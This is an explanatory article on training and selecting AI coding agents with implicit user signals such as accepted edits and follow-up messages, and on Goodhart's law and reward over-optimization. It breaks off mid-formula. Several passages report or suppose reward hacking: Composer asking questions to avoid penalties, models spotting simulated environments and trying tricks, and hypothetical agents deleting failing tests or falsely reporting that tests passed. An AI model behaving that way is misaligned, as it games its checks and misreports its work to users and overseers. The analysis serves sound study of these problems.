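# What happens when AI agents are optimized against implicit user signals

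## What are implicit user signals, and how do they become targets?

An implicit user signal is user behaviour that a company treats as evidence of how well its product works, although the user did not intend it as feedback. Search engines have long used such signals, including which results people click. They now also matter for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as file editing or web access. The software around an agent automatically records what the user and the agent do, such as whether the user accepted a change, stopped the agent halfway, or closed the window. Companies use these records, called telemetry, to judge how well an agent works. Some also use them to train agents, compare versions, or set goals for staff. Each of these uses makes the signal a target, which can change how agents and people behave and how much the signal still reveals about failures.

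Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which leave unusually complete records. Much of it is companies' accounts of their own products.

### One session and its records

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a second currency to a shop's checkout page. The agent proposes an edit to the code that formats prices, and she accepts it. When it starts rewriting the tax module, she stops it and types that the total is still wrong and it should leave the tax code alone. The agent corrects the total. She deletes one function she dislikes, commits the rest (saves it to the project's history) and ends the session. Later she opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her changes into the shared code, and a colleague merges it the next day.

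The first signal in the log is the accepted edit, which is usually taken to mean that the edit was good. The acceptance rate is the number of edits accepted divided by the number shown. This measure comes from autocompletion, where a programmer either takes the suggested line or keeps typing. With agents, it is less clear what counts as an acceptance. GitHub, the code-hosting company behind the Copilot assistant, counts a click on "apply to file" or on the Copy button, but not copying the same code with Ctrl+C. When Copilot's agent writes edits directly into files, GitHub leaves them out of its suggestion metrics and counts them as lines added. An acceptance may therefore mean only that someone wanted to paste the code elsewhere and look at it. It may also involve no decision at all, since new users of the Claude Code agent approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, according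 to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on a study by Claude Code's maker, the AI company Anthropic.

Whether an edit survives seems like better evidence, since the user has had time to find fault with it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted in to publishing their logs, and traced which lines of committed code came from the agent. About 59% of all agent-written code reached a commit, compared with 65% in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines. The higher figure could mean that the agent's output fitted the request better or that users looked less closely, and the study does not establish which. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security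 vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines in vibe-coded work, against 0.15 where human and agent wrote the code together. The tasks may also have differed, so this does not prove carelessness, but it does show that a higher share of kept code can go with less safe code.

Users also give an implicit signal when they stop the agent. Anthropic measures how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. An interruption suggests that the agent was going wrong, as it was with the tax module. Baumann and colleagues found interruptions in 4.5% of turns (a turn is one user message and the agent's work in reply). When they inspected the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, they found that one of the most common patterns was a user cutting the session off before the agent had delivered anything useful. But a language model had assigned those ratings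 from the transcripts, and it may have rated these sessions low partly because the interruption left little finished work to rate.

An interruption can also be a sign of competent supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often, stepping in when something looks unusual. The Decoder describes the increase in interruptions as small. Conversely, a company may count an uninterrupted turn as a sign of satisfaction when the user had gone to do something else.

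The annoyed follow-up seems the least ambiguous of these signals. Defined broadly as a correction, a rejection or a report of failure, it followed about 46% of turns in the SWE-chat data. Companies take such a message to mean that the previous response was bad, but sometimes the response was fine and the user wanted something else. tianpan.co's *The Feedback Loop You Never Closed* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, makes this point about retries. The SWE-chat data offers some support, since users redirected the goal midway in about 8% of sessions outside vibe coding. Automatic classifiers also introduce errors. At Google, Nam, Salawa and Chandra found in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) that their sentiment classifier often mistook pasted error messages for anger, and they had to add a step to separate log text from the developer's own words.

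A session that ends without complaint is usually taken to mean that the work is done, but the user may equally have given up or, in tianpan.co's example, had a meeting. How a company scores these silent exits matters a good deal. The average success rating in SWE-chat was 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated that it would drop to 66 if users had abandoned a further 10% of sessions and each of these scored zero, and to 51 if they had abandoned a further 30%.

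The last signal is the merge. GitHub reports how many pull requests its cloud agent created, how many of those a team merged, and the median time to merge. A quick merge suggests clean code, but it can also mean the reviewer was in a hurry.

### Why companies read behaviour instead of asking

An explicit reaction is a verdict the user chooses to give, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. The line between explicit and implicit signals is not perfectly sharp. Our developer's "the total is still wrong" is deliberate criticism, but it counts as an implicit signal because she wrote it to get the agent to fix the total, not to give the company a rating.

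Users rarely give explicit feedback. Nam and colleagues studied about 36,000 turns from 372 professional developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks in 2025. The developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on 0.6% of turns. A classifier found positive or negative sentiment in their next message on about 8%, and it agreed with human judges on 75% of the turns they checked. People tend to write back when something needs fixing, and the classifier labeled about seven turns negative for every positive one.

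*Implicit User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, a study of two large collections of chat logs, describes asking users directly for feedback as costly and disruptive. Behavioural records don't interrupt users, though the paper's subtitle calls implicit feedback "noisy as a learning signal". These records also accumulate quickly. For a single report on how people use Claude Code, Anthropic drew on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people.

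Production records also appeal to companies that train their own models because they come from real users doing real tasks. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, normally trains its Composer model in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company's own account, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that the person directing the agent is harder to simulate than the computer, and that a simulated user introduces modelling errors into the training.

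These records still don't measure correctness. As Nam and colleagues point out, a user can be pleased with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or frustrated by a correct one they don't understand. This applies equally to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and to the tone of a user's messages.

### Rewards, proxies and Goodhart's law

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a procedure gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In a very simple scheme, an edit might get +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if she reverts it. When such feedback is too rare, developers can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the feedback an output would get, and use the prediction as the reward.

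In an A/B test, the company randomly gives some users one version of a product and other users another, then compares the records. The test involves no training. Because users are assigned at random, a large enough difference between the groups very probably comes from the versions, but the test doesn't show why it arose. If users keep more edits from version B, its code may be better or may only look better.

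In all of these cases the company uses a proxy, a quantity it can measure in place of the one it cares about. For example, it measures how many edits users keep instead of how useful the code is. The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary economics.

Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, found what looked like a stable statistical relationship between the amount of money in the British economy, incomes and interest rates. The Bank adopted a broad measure of money, £M3, as its main gauge, and used his work as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending. Within a couple of years the relationship broke down. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart attributes much of this to the banks, which had begun to compete by offering far more attractive interest rates on deposits. At one point some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a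 loan and depositing the money again, which inflated £M3 without any matching change in the economy. The relationship held up for M1, a narrower measure that the Bank had not chosen as its gauge. Goodhart noticed that in other countries, too, the relationship almost always failed worst for whichever measure the central bank had chosen.

He turned this into a joke at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, whose papers the Reserve Bank of Australia published the following year. A regularity that someone has observed in the statistics, he wrote, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now quote a shorter version from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which is about the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is more absolute than Goodhart's,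 which described a tendency. In Central Bank Online's *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person text that a blog has reposted, he says his claim rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Later writers have distinguished several mechanisms behind the tendency.

### Three ways a signal becomes a target

A company can use a user signal as a training reward, as the criterion for choosing which version to release, or as a goal for a product team or a workforce.

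Training is the most direct way to turn implicit user signals into targets. Cursor serves a version of Composer to its users, converts their responses into rewards, adjusts the model, and tests the result before release. The cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough to keep the data on-policy, or nearly so, meaning that users are responding to the same version of the model that Cursor is training. Cursor has had to repair its reward formulas when the model learned to exploit them.

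Choosing between versions is a different source of pressure, and it is easy to overlook because the model never receives a reward. A company might build ten versions of an agent without using any user data, test them all on users, and release the one whose edits survive most often. If a version's edit survival rate depends on how good its code is and how convincing its explanations are, and the ten versions vary equally and independently in both, then the winner will, on average, owe as much of its lead to convincing explanations as to good code. If the company repeats this over several generations, building each from the last winner, the agent will grow steadily more persuasive without being trained to persuade.

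The measures for this kind of selection already exist. Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer 1.5 in which agent edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. They present these figures as evidence of improvement, but do not say that the figures decided the release and give no sample size or margin of error. Still, once a company describes progress this way, a version that scores worse becomes hard to ship, even if its code is better.

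Giving a team a target for a signal can distort the signal even if the model doesn't change. For example, a product team might be trying to raise the acceptance rate of its code suggestions. Users see 100 suggestions and accept 30. The team then hides the 40 suggestions that users are least likely to want, 4 of which they would have accepted. Users now accept 26 of 60, so the rate rises from 30% to 43% even though they accept less code than before. Hiding weak suggestions may well be a good idea, since it spares users some clutter, but the higher rate doesn't show whether it is.

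In a workforce, the pressure falls on the users themselves. GitHub's per-user reports contain a developer's login, prompts sent, suggestions accepted and credits consumed, and its dashboards sort employees into phases of AI adoption. Someone reaches the "Agent first" phase by using one qualifying agent tool on at least two days out of 28. Automated code review counts as such a tool, even when Copilot reviews a pull request by default and the developer never engages with it. Someone who chats with Copilot every day but never lets it complete or edit code can stay among the "Passive users". GitHub sets no quota, but it suggests enabling Copilot code review as one way to deepen adoption. Under these rules, that could move people up a phase without any change in how they work.

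If an employer set a quota, its developers could meet it by starting an agent on two days a month, or by clicking Copy instead of pressing Ctrl+C. Their managers might not look into it closely. Goodhart observed, in a text reposted by Central Bank Online, that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they met it, and may hesitate to intervene when they see others manipulating the result.

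## How is user behaviour turned into a training reward?

Cursor has published an unusually clear example of a reward built from user behaviour, which it used for its autocompletion model, Tab. Tab is not an agent, but Cursor later applied a similar approach to its agent model, Composer. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The company's accounts of its training use the old name.

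### A reward for one suggestion

Tab, a model that handles over 400 million requests a day, predicts what a programmer will do next whenever she types a character or moves the cursor. The editor may show this prediction as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. The code often doesn't determine what she will do next, and wrong suggestions distract her, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

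One way to avoid showing unwelcome suggestions is to add a separate filter. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a filter that Parth Thakkar found in GitHub Copilot in 2022. It combined 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, into a score, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's best guess is that the score estimated how likely the user was to accept the suggestion. Cursor instead wanted the model itself to stop producing unwelcome suggestions, so it built that preference into the reward.

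In Jain's simplified version, the model receives 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if she rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The average reward is positive exactly when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average, so the model does better by showing nothing.

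The threshold is a product decision about how much distraction a useful suggestion is worth. At these values, one acceptance makes up for three rejections. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the threshold would be 50%. No single threshold suits everyone. Some developers told GitHub that its edit suggestions appeared too readily, while others wanted them immediately and continuously. Cursor's real reward is more complicated than the example because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more there.

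### The policy gradient and on-policy data

Cursor uses a policy gradient method to train the model from individual acceptances and rejections, without ever giving it *p*. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Here the actions are showing one of the possible suggestions or showing nothing. The model picks an action partly at random, the user responds, and the algorithm makes that action more likely if the reward was positive and less likely if it was negative.

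The underlying formula is

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights, J for the average reward, s for the state of the code, a for the action, π for the probability the model gave that action, and R for the reward. The left side is the direction in which to change the weights so that the average reward rises fastest. Cursor can't calculate this directly, because it would need to know how users respond to every possible suggestion. But it can estimate the right side from a sample, since it knows the model's probabilities and can see whether the user pressed Tab.

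Suppose the model shows a certain kind of completion half the time, and users accept one in ten of those shown. In 100 situations, it shows 50 completions, of which users accept 5 and reject 45. Each acceptance earns a reward of 0.75 and each rejection −0.25, so the total is 5 × 0.75 − 45 × 0.25 = −7.5. Because the total is negative, the update makes the model show this kind of completion less often.

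The E in the formula is an average over actions drawn from the current model, so the data should be on-policy. Suppose the updated model shows the completion in only 10 of 100 situations. The old log then contains five times too many cases of it, and no reactions to suggestions that only the new version would make. Engineers can reweight old records to correct the proportions, but this adds noise and can't supply the missing reactions. Cursor therefore kept releasing new versions of Tab to users throughout the day. In September 2025, it needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

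### What improved in Tab

Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same number of opportunities, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

The main change was that users rejected fewer suggestions. Cursor doesn't publish the accept rate, but suppose users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 70. The new model would show 79 suggestions instead of 100, and users would accept about 30 and reject about 49. This benefits users if unwanted suggestions break their concentration, but it doesn't give them more help.

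It's also unclear how much better the suggestions became. If the old model had withheld 21% of its suggestions, all of them ones that nobody would have accepted, its accept rate would have risen by 27%. The published figures are therefore equally consistent with a model that only learned to withhold bad suggestions very accurately and with one that withheld them less accurately but also wrote somewhat better suggestions.

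### GitHub's move away from acceptance

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour "a high volume of simple and short suggestions". A closing bracket, for example, is easy to accept but saves only one keystroke. GitHub later broadened its measures, and it warns that a narrow focus on acceptance can improve the metrics without making developers happy.

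It now also tracks accepted-and-retained characters, the amount of suggested text that users accept and then leave in place. It reported that a newer completion model had 20% more accepted-and-retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. The character count corrects for the bias towards short suggestions, but it could introduce a bias towards long ones, since a wordy suggestion counts for more than a concise one that does the same job.

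GitHub trained the completion model with rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness. An early version produced overlong completions with too many comments, and GitHub then added a penalty for unnecessary commentary. GitHub doesn't say whether the character count was responsible for the excessive length.

GitHub describes using a large reasoning model as a grader to train next-edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that proposes changes to code the developer has already written. The grader scores each proposed edit against written criteria, including whether the edit is correct and whether the change is easy to read on screen, and the reward comes from these scores. GitHub regularly examines the trained model's output and updates the criteria when it finds new kinds of unhelpful edits. Grading requires neither a user's reaction nor a known right answer, so GitHub can train on far more code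 than users have responded to. However, a grader only estimates what developers want.

GitHub had earlier tried training a model on pull requests to suggest a programmer's next edit. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests show the finished change but not the steps that led to it, and they contain almost no examples of when to leave code alone. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers and trained on those.

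User behaviour still influences which next-edit model GitHub releases. The company trains dozens of candidates a month and runs the most promising in A/B tests that track how often users accept or hide suggestions. This favours models whose suggestions users accept, even though acceptance is not the training reward. Over one summer, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates without finding one good enough to replace the existing model.

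The calculation used for Cursor Tab also works with GitHub's results for three releases. Each row compares the new model with the one then in production. The last column is the product of the changes in the shown and acceptance rates, assuming that both are relative changes over the same number of opportunities.

| Release | Shown rate | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
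|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% |

The November release had the largest rise in acceptance rate, but users probably accepted slightly fewer suggestions than before. The April release had the smallest rise, and users accepted many more suggestions. Ranking these releases by acceptance rate therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by the number of accepted suggestions. GitHub had reasons to prefer models that made fewer suggestions, since developers had complained of too many before the May release.

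### The Composer loop

An agent is harder to score than a suggestion. Composer may edit several files, run commands and explain its work, and the user may keep some of this and object to the rest.

Jackson and colleagues describe a five-hour training cycle in which Cursor derives the rewards from billions of tokens (word fragments) of sessions with the current version of Composer. The updated model may still be worse in some way that the reward missed, so Cursor releases it only if a set of tests shows no significant regressions.

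One of these tests is CursorBench, which uses tasks from the sessions of Cursor's engineers. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median of 181 changed lines per task, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, a widely used public benchmark of software repairs. Cursor separately tests how the model handles interruptions and whether it edits code when the user has only asked a question. Such tests can catch a version that gets better reactions from users but does worse work, as long as they cover what got worse.

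Cursor has disclosed much less about the reward itself. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, says the company looks for signals that a user was "happy or sad" about a particular output. He would not describe the reward signal in Composer's main training.

In Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5, edit persistence rose and users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, but latency also fell by 10.3%. People may complain less when they wait less for a response, so some of the drop in dissatisfied messages could be due to speed rather than better code.

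### Why Cursor trains on both simulated and real sessions

Most of Composer 2's reinforcement learning took place in simulated sessions, with rewards for correct and concise code that follows good engineering practice. A simulation lets the model attempt the same task many times. Suppose it makes 16 attempts, of which 12 succeed and score 1 and 4 fail and score 0. The algorithm can subtract the average score, 0.75, from each result, which gives each success 0.25 and each failure −0.75. Because all the attempts are at the same task, its difficulty doesn't skew the comparison.

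Cursor gets only one attempt at a real request. If the user keeps the edit, the agent may have done well or the request may have been easy, and the algorithm needs many other sessions to tell which. This helps explain why Jackson and colleagues need large batches to make progress even with on-policy data. Failures also do more harm when a real person is waiting. Cassano adds that people won't use a bad model or give it feedback, so live training can only improve a model that is already good. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplied infrastructure for the training, calls the live stage the "cherry on top".

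Cursor argues for live training partly because users are hard to simulate, and partly because real users make cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score and nothing outside the benchmark exposes it, but people who need working code are less forgiving. Cassano says that models can sometimes tell when they are in a simulated environment, and then try tricks to get a better reward. Jackson and colleagues conclude that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model, and that each attempt to cheat becomes a bug report.

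I think this argument is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes what is hardest to achieve.

Users can only penalize cheating that they notice, and the penalty only affects training if the reward records it. Composer learned to avoid penalties by asking questions instead of making risky edits, and its reward encouraged the habit. Cursor discovered the problem in live use by monitoring how often the model edited code, a measurement separate from the reward.

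### Longer tasks bring rarer and later feedback

In March 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected future agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. They thought this would make feedback less frequent but "crisper", because the user would judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Tasks have since become longer. *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta*, a French news report from October 2026, describes a Cursor product that keeps context over months of work and delegates tasks to thousands of sub-agents.

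Longer tasks give users fewer chances to provide feedback. An agent that returns to the user every 15 minutes can get feedback 32 times in an eight-hour day, while one that returns every four hours can get it twice. Longer tasks also make it harder to keep the data on-policy, meaning generated by the current model. If Cursor updates the model every five hours and a task takes eight, the user's feedback is about a version that Cursor has already replaced. Cassano says Cursor is trying to shorten its update cycle for now but will eventually have to lengthen it as tasks get longer.

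A single verdict on a long task also gives little information about which steps were good, which is known as the credit assignment problem. In the simplest policy gradient methods, the same reward applies to every action in a session, so when a session succeeds, its mistakes become more likely too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error, and then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the error barely affects the final reward.

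To correct a mistake, Cursor inserts a short hint where it occurred, such as a list of available tools. The hint lowers the probability that the model assigns to the wrong tool. Cursor then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. This feedback is precise, but Cursor constructs the hint, so the correction reflects the company's view of good behaviour, which may differ from the user's.

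Even when users' verdicts exist, they can be hard to connect to the work being judged. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied about 152,000 segments of real agent use, each made up of one request and the agent's work on it. The amount of the agent's code that survived could be determined for only 4% of segments, and whether a pull request was merged for only 6%.

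To use the rest, they had a language model label each segment for 24 features, such as whether the agent misunderstood the request or the user asked it to undo something. They then trained a critic, a model that predicts both these features and the eventual outcome. Code survival was a better training label than merging, even though it was rarer. One likely reason is that a merge gives the same label to every segment that contributed to a pull request, including those whose code someone later replaced.

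A critic trained only on benchmark tasks did no better than chance at predicting real outcomes. Using the critic trained on real use to choose among eight attempts at SWE-bench tasks raised the success rate by 15.9 percentage points over random choice, on the subset where reranking was possible. This suggests that sparse user signals carry information about whether code works, although choosing among finished attempts puts less optimization pressure on the critic than training a model against it.

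### Training on what users write back

Follow-up messages are more common than merges and often arrive while the task is still under way. Users can also use them to explain what went wrong. Several groups trained on these messages in 2026.

The largest of these efforts with published details comes from Alibaba's Qwen Team, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team used about 536,000 rounds of conversation between senior engineers at the company and a coding assistant. A language model judged from each user message whether the user approved of the previous response. A message such as "no, revert it" counted as negative, and so did repeating the same request in different words. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of rounds were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive, since satisfied users mostly moved on to their next request.

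The judge also recorded whether the user's criticism was fair. If the assistant had followed its instructions and the user still rejected the work, the judge labelled the round negative but the criticism unreasonable. The training formulas use only the positive, neutral or negative label, so an unfair rejection would still count against the model unless the team removed it beforehand.

The team compared different ways of using these labels. The baseline trained the model to imitate all the recorded responses equally. Giving rejected responses slightly less weight, and approved ones slightly more, raised the average score on three SWE-bench versions from 41.8% to 44.4%. Ignoring rejected responses altogether lowered the average to 37.2%, which suggests that the model could still learn much from them.

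Reweighting responses only changes how strongly the model imitates them. The team's preferred method, Span-KTO, can also push the model away from a response. It trains the model to raise the probability of approved responses and lower that of rejected ones, relative to a frozen earlier copy of the model. With Span-KTO, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from the baseline's 54.2% to 59.8%, and the score on an internal software engineering benchmark rose from 14.8% to 28.1%.

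These are the company's own results, but they are useful evidence for implicit signals. SWE-bench checks code with tests, so the model didn't improve its score simply by pleasing users. The comparison does not show whether user reactions make a better reward than tests, because the baseline was trained by imitation.

The Qwen Team chose not to train a reward model on the feedback. It argues that users' intentions are too varied for a fixed model to capture, and that a stronger agent would exploit the gaps. Its approach still depends on a language model to interpret users' messages and label the conversations, and that model can make mistakes. But the agent trains on a fixed set of these conversations, so it can't try new responses during training to find ones that the labelling model misreads.

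*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) takes the training signal directly from the user's words. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, the model adds an explanation, and the user objects. The method gives the model the objection and recalculates the probability of each word in its original answer. The signal for a word is

log π(word | request, objection) − log π(word | request)

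with the earlier words of the answer included in both terms. The added explanation becomes less likely once the model has seen the objection, so its words get negative values, and training discourages them. This is similar to Cursor's hints, except that the user supplies the correction. It works well if the user is right. If she wrongly objects to correct code and the model defers to her, the method could train it to produce her mistake unprompted.

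*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) combines this kind of word-by-word correction with an overall score for the response. It uses whatever follows an agent's action, such as a user's reply or the output of a command. Command output arrives immediately and doesn't depend on anyone's mood, but it can only reveal problems that the command checks for.

User behaviour can also be used in training without being the reward. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses the SWE-chat logs to build simulated users who respond as real developers did. The agent trains on conversations with them, but its reward comes from running the code. For software repair tasks, the reward is the share of failing tests that the agent gets to pass, and it drops to zero if the agent breaks a test that previously passed. The agent can't raise this score by sounding convincing, but it also isn't penalized for rewriting a module the user told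 it to leave alone, as long as the tests still pass.

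## Why does a useful signal go wrong when it is optimized?

When a company optimizes an agent for user approval, the agent probably improves up to a point, because users generally approve of good work more often than bad work. The Qwen Team's gains from training on user messages suggest this. But users also approve of code because it looks tidy or because the agent sounds sure of itself, and the same optimization strengthens these qualities. Whether the agent ends up better or worse depends on how much these qualities vary, how easily the agent can produce them, and how hard the company optimizes.

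### The simplest case: half the gain is real

Suppose a signal S is the sum of the true value of an agent's work, V, and its surface appeal, A:

S = V + A

Suppose also that V and A are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of the winner's lead then comes from appeal, as in the earlier example of a company that releases its best-scoring version.

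With ten versions, the winner's signal is on average 2.18 above the mean, of which 1.09 is a real gain in value. If the company could measure value directly, it would gain 1.54. Choosing by the flawed signal therefore achieves 71% of the possible improvement, but the improvement shown on the company's dashboard is twice the real one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. With both means at zero, it is

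E[V | S = s] = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(A))

If appeal has twice the standard deviation of value, its variance is four times as large, and only a fifth of the gain is a gain in value.

A company that knows these variances can discount its results accordingly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this problem as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since you can "just use Bayes". Discounting every version by the same factor doesn't change which one scores highest, so the discount affects the company's choice only when some signals are noisier than others, for example because it tested one version on 200 users and another on 20,000.

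In this simple case, harder selection never makes the agent worse. The gain is smaller than it looks, but it keeps growing with the number of versions tested. Optimization does harm only if something else goes wrong.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimization can break the relationship between a proxy and a goal. The paper's own examples involve windmills, school tests and cobras. The agent examples below are hypothetical.

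The case just calculated is *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization leads to situations unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the signal and the goal. Users may read most 50-line edits before keeping them, so keeping one is decent evidence of its quality. If an agent learns to submit 3,000-line edits, few users will read them in full, and keeping one becomes much weaker evidence. A company can also cause the problem by fitting too simple a rule to a narrow range of data. If satisfaction rises as explanations grow from 50 to 200 words, that doesn't mean users want 2,000-word explanations.

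*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the company changes the signal in a way that doesn't improve quality. Sessions with few interruptions may tend to be those in which the agent is doing well. If the company moves the stop button into a menu, interruptions will fall, but the work will be no better. In a subtler version, the signal and quality share a cause. Clear task descriptions may lead both to better code and to fewer follow-up messages. If the company gives everyone a template for writing clear descriptions, both will improve, but the remaining differences in follow-ups will mostly reflect other things, such as users' patience. Follow-ups will then be a weaker indicator of code quality than before.

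*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone with different goals who responds to the measure. If managers reward accepted lines, a developer can have an agent write code, then accept and delete it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. An agent could also exploit the measure, for instance by deleting a failing test before the user sees it.

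These variants often occur together, but they need different remedies. More data from current users makes a noisy signal more precise, but it doesn't show how people will treat 3,000-line edits, and it can't make interruptions informative again once the interrupt button is hard to find.

### When appeal has the heavier tail

Now suppose that the company selects among individual outputs, and that appeal is zero in 999 of every 1,000. The remaining output falsely reports that all tests passed, which raises its signal by 20, but its actual work is on average as good as the rest. The table shows the average true value of the output with the highest signal, both in this case and in the simplest case.

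| Candidates | Evenly varying appeal | Rare fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.50 |

With 100 candidates, there is a 90% chance that none is a fake, in which case the company picks the output that really is best. With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance of at least one fake, and the company always picks a fake if there is one. With 10,000, there are about ten fakes, and the company picks the best of those.

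That slight recovery occurs because all the fakes are equally appealing. If their appeal instead has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, a larger pool keeps producing more extreme cases. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if such an error is independent of value and value has a sufficiently lighter tail, outputs chosen by extreme selection are on average no better than unselected ones. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, the average value of the selected outputs rises without limit as selection becomes more extreme, provided that value has no upper bound.

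*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also found that the tail of the error is critical. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the relative thickness of the two tails as the main factor, but notes that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

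A company can't reliably tell which case it is in by checking whether its best-scoring versions are also its best. In the simplest case, the correlation between signal and value is 0.71 overall but only about 0.30 among the top 1% of versions, even though harder selection still helps. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this pattern benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. They show that when value and error are normally distributed, the correlation between signal and value approaches zero as selection gets harder, even if value and error are related. Value still keeps rising as long as it varies more than the error.

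But light tails aren't enough on their own. Suppose users recognize excellent and terrible code but are very unsure about middling code, so they rate some of it far too high and some far too low, though their ratings are right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a distribution like this, in which the most extreme signals come almost entirely from middling work and strong selection again gains nothing.

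### When appeal is cheaper than value

Selection can only exploit existing differences between candidates, but training can create new ones, so it also matters how easily the agent can produce each quality.

Suppose an agent has 12 steps for a task. Each step spent checking the code adds 1 to the true value and 1 to the signal. Each step spent polishing its summary adds 3 to the signal and nothing to the value. If the agent spends 10 steps on checks and 2 on the summary, the signal is 16 and the value is 10. If it spends all 12 on the summary, the signal rises to 36 and the value drops to 0.

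Real agents get diminishing returns from improving a summary, so they would probably keep doing some checks, but optimization still pushes them in the same direction. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that training in general shifts towards producing surface features that score well, because this is easier than improving the underlying reasoning.

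True value can fall below where it started because the agent here uses steps on appeal that would otherwise have gone into the work. In the simplest case, appeal takes no steps away from the work, so the agent can increase both appeal and true value.

### The over-optimization curve

Researchers had often seen models get worse when trained too hard against a reward model, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the effect systematically. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models on labels from the large one and optimized language models against these proxies.

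They used two methods. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model produces *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. For both, they used the KL divergence to measure how far the resulting behaviour had moved from the original model's. The divergence is zero if two models behave identically and grows as the new one more often produces outputs that were rare from the old one. For best-of-*n*, it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers.

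The curves that fitted their results were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-*n*

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

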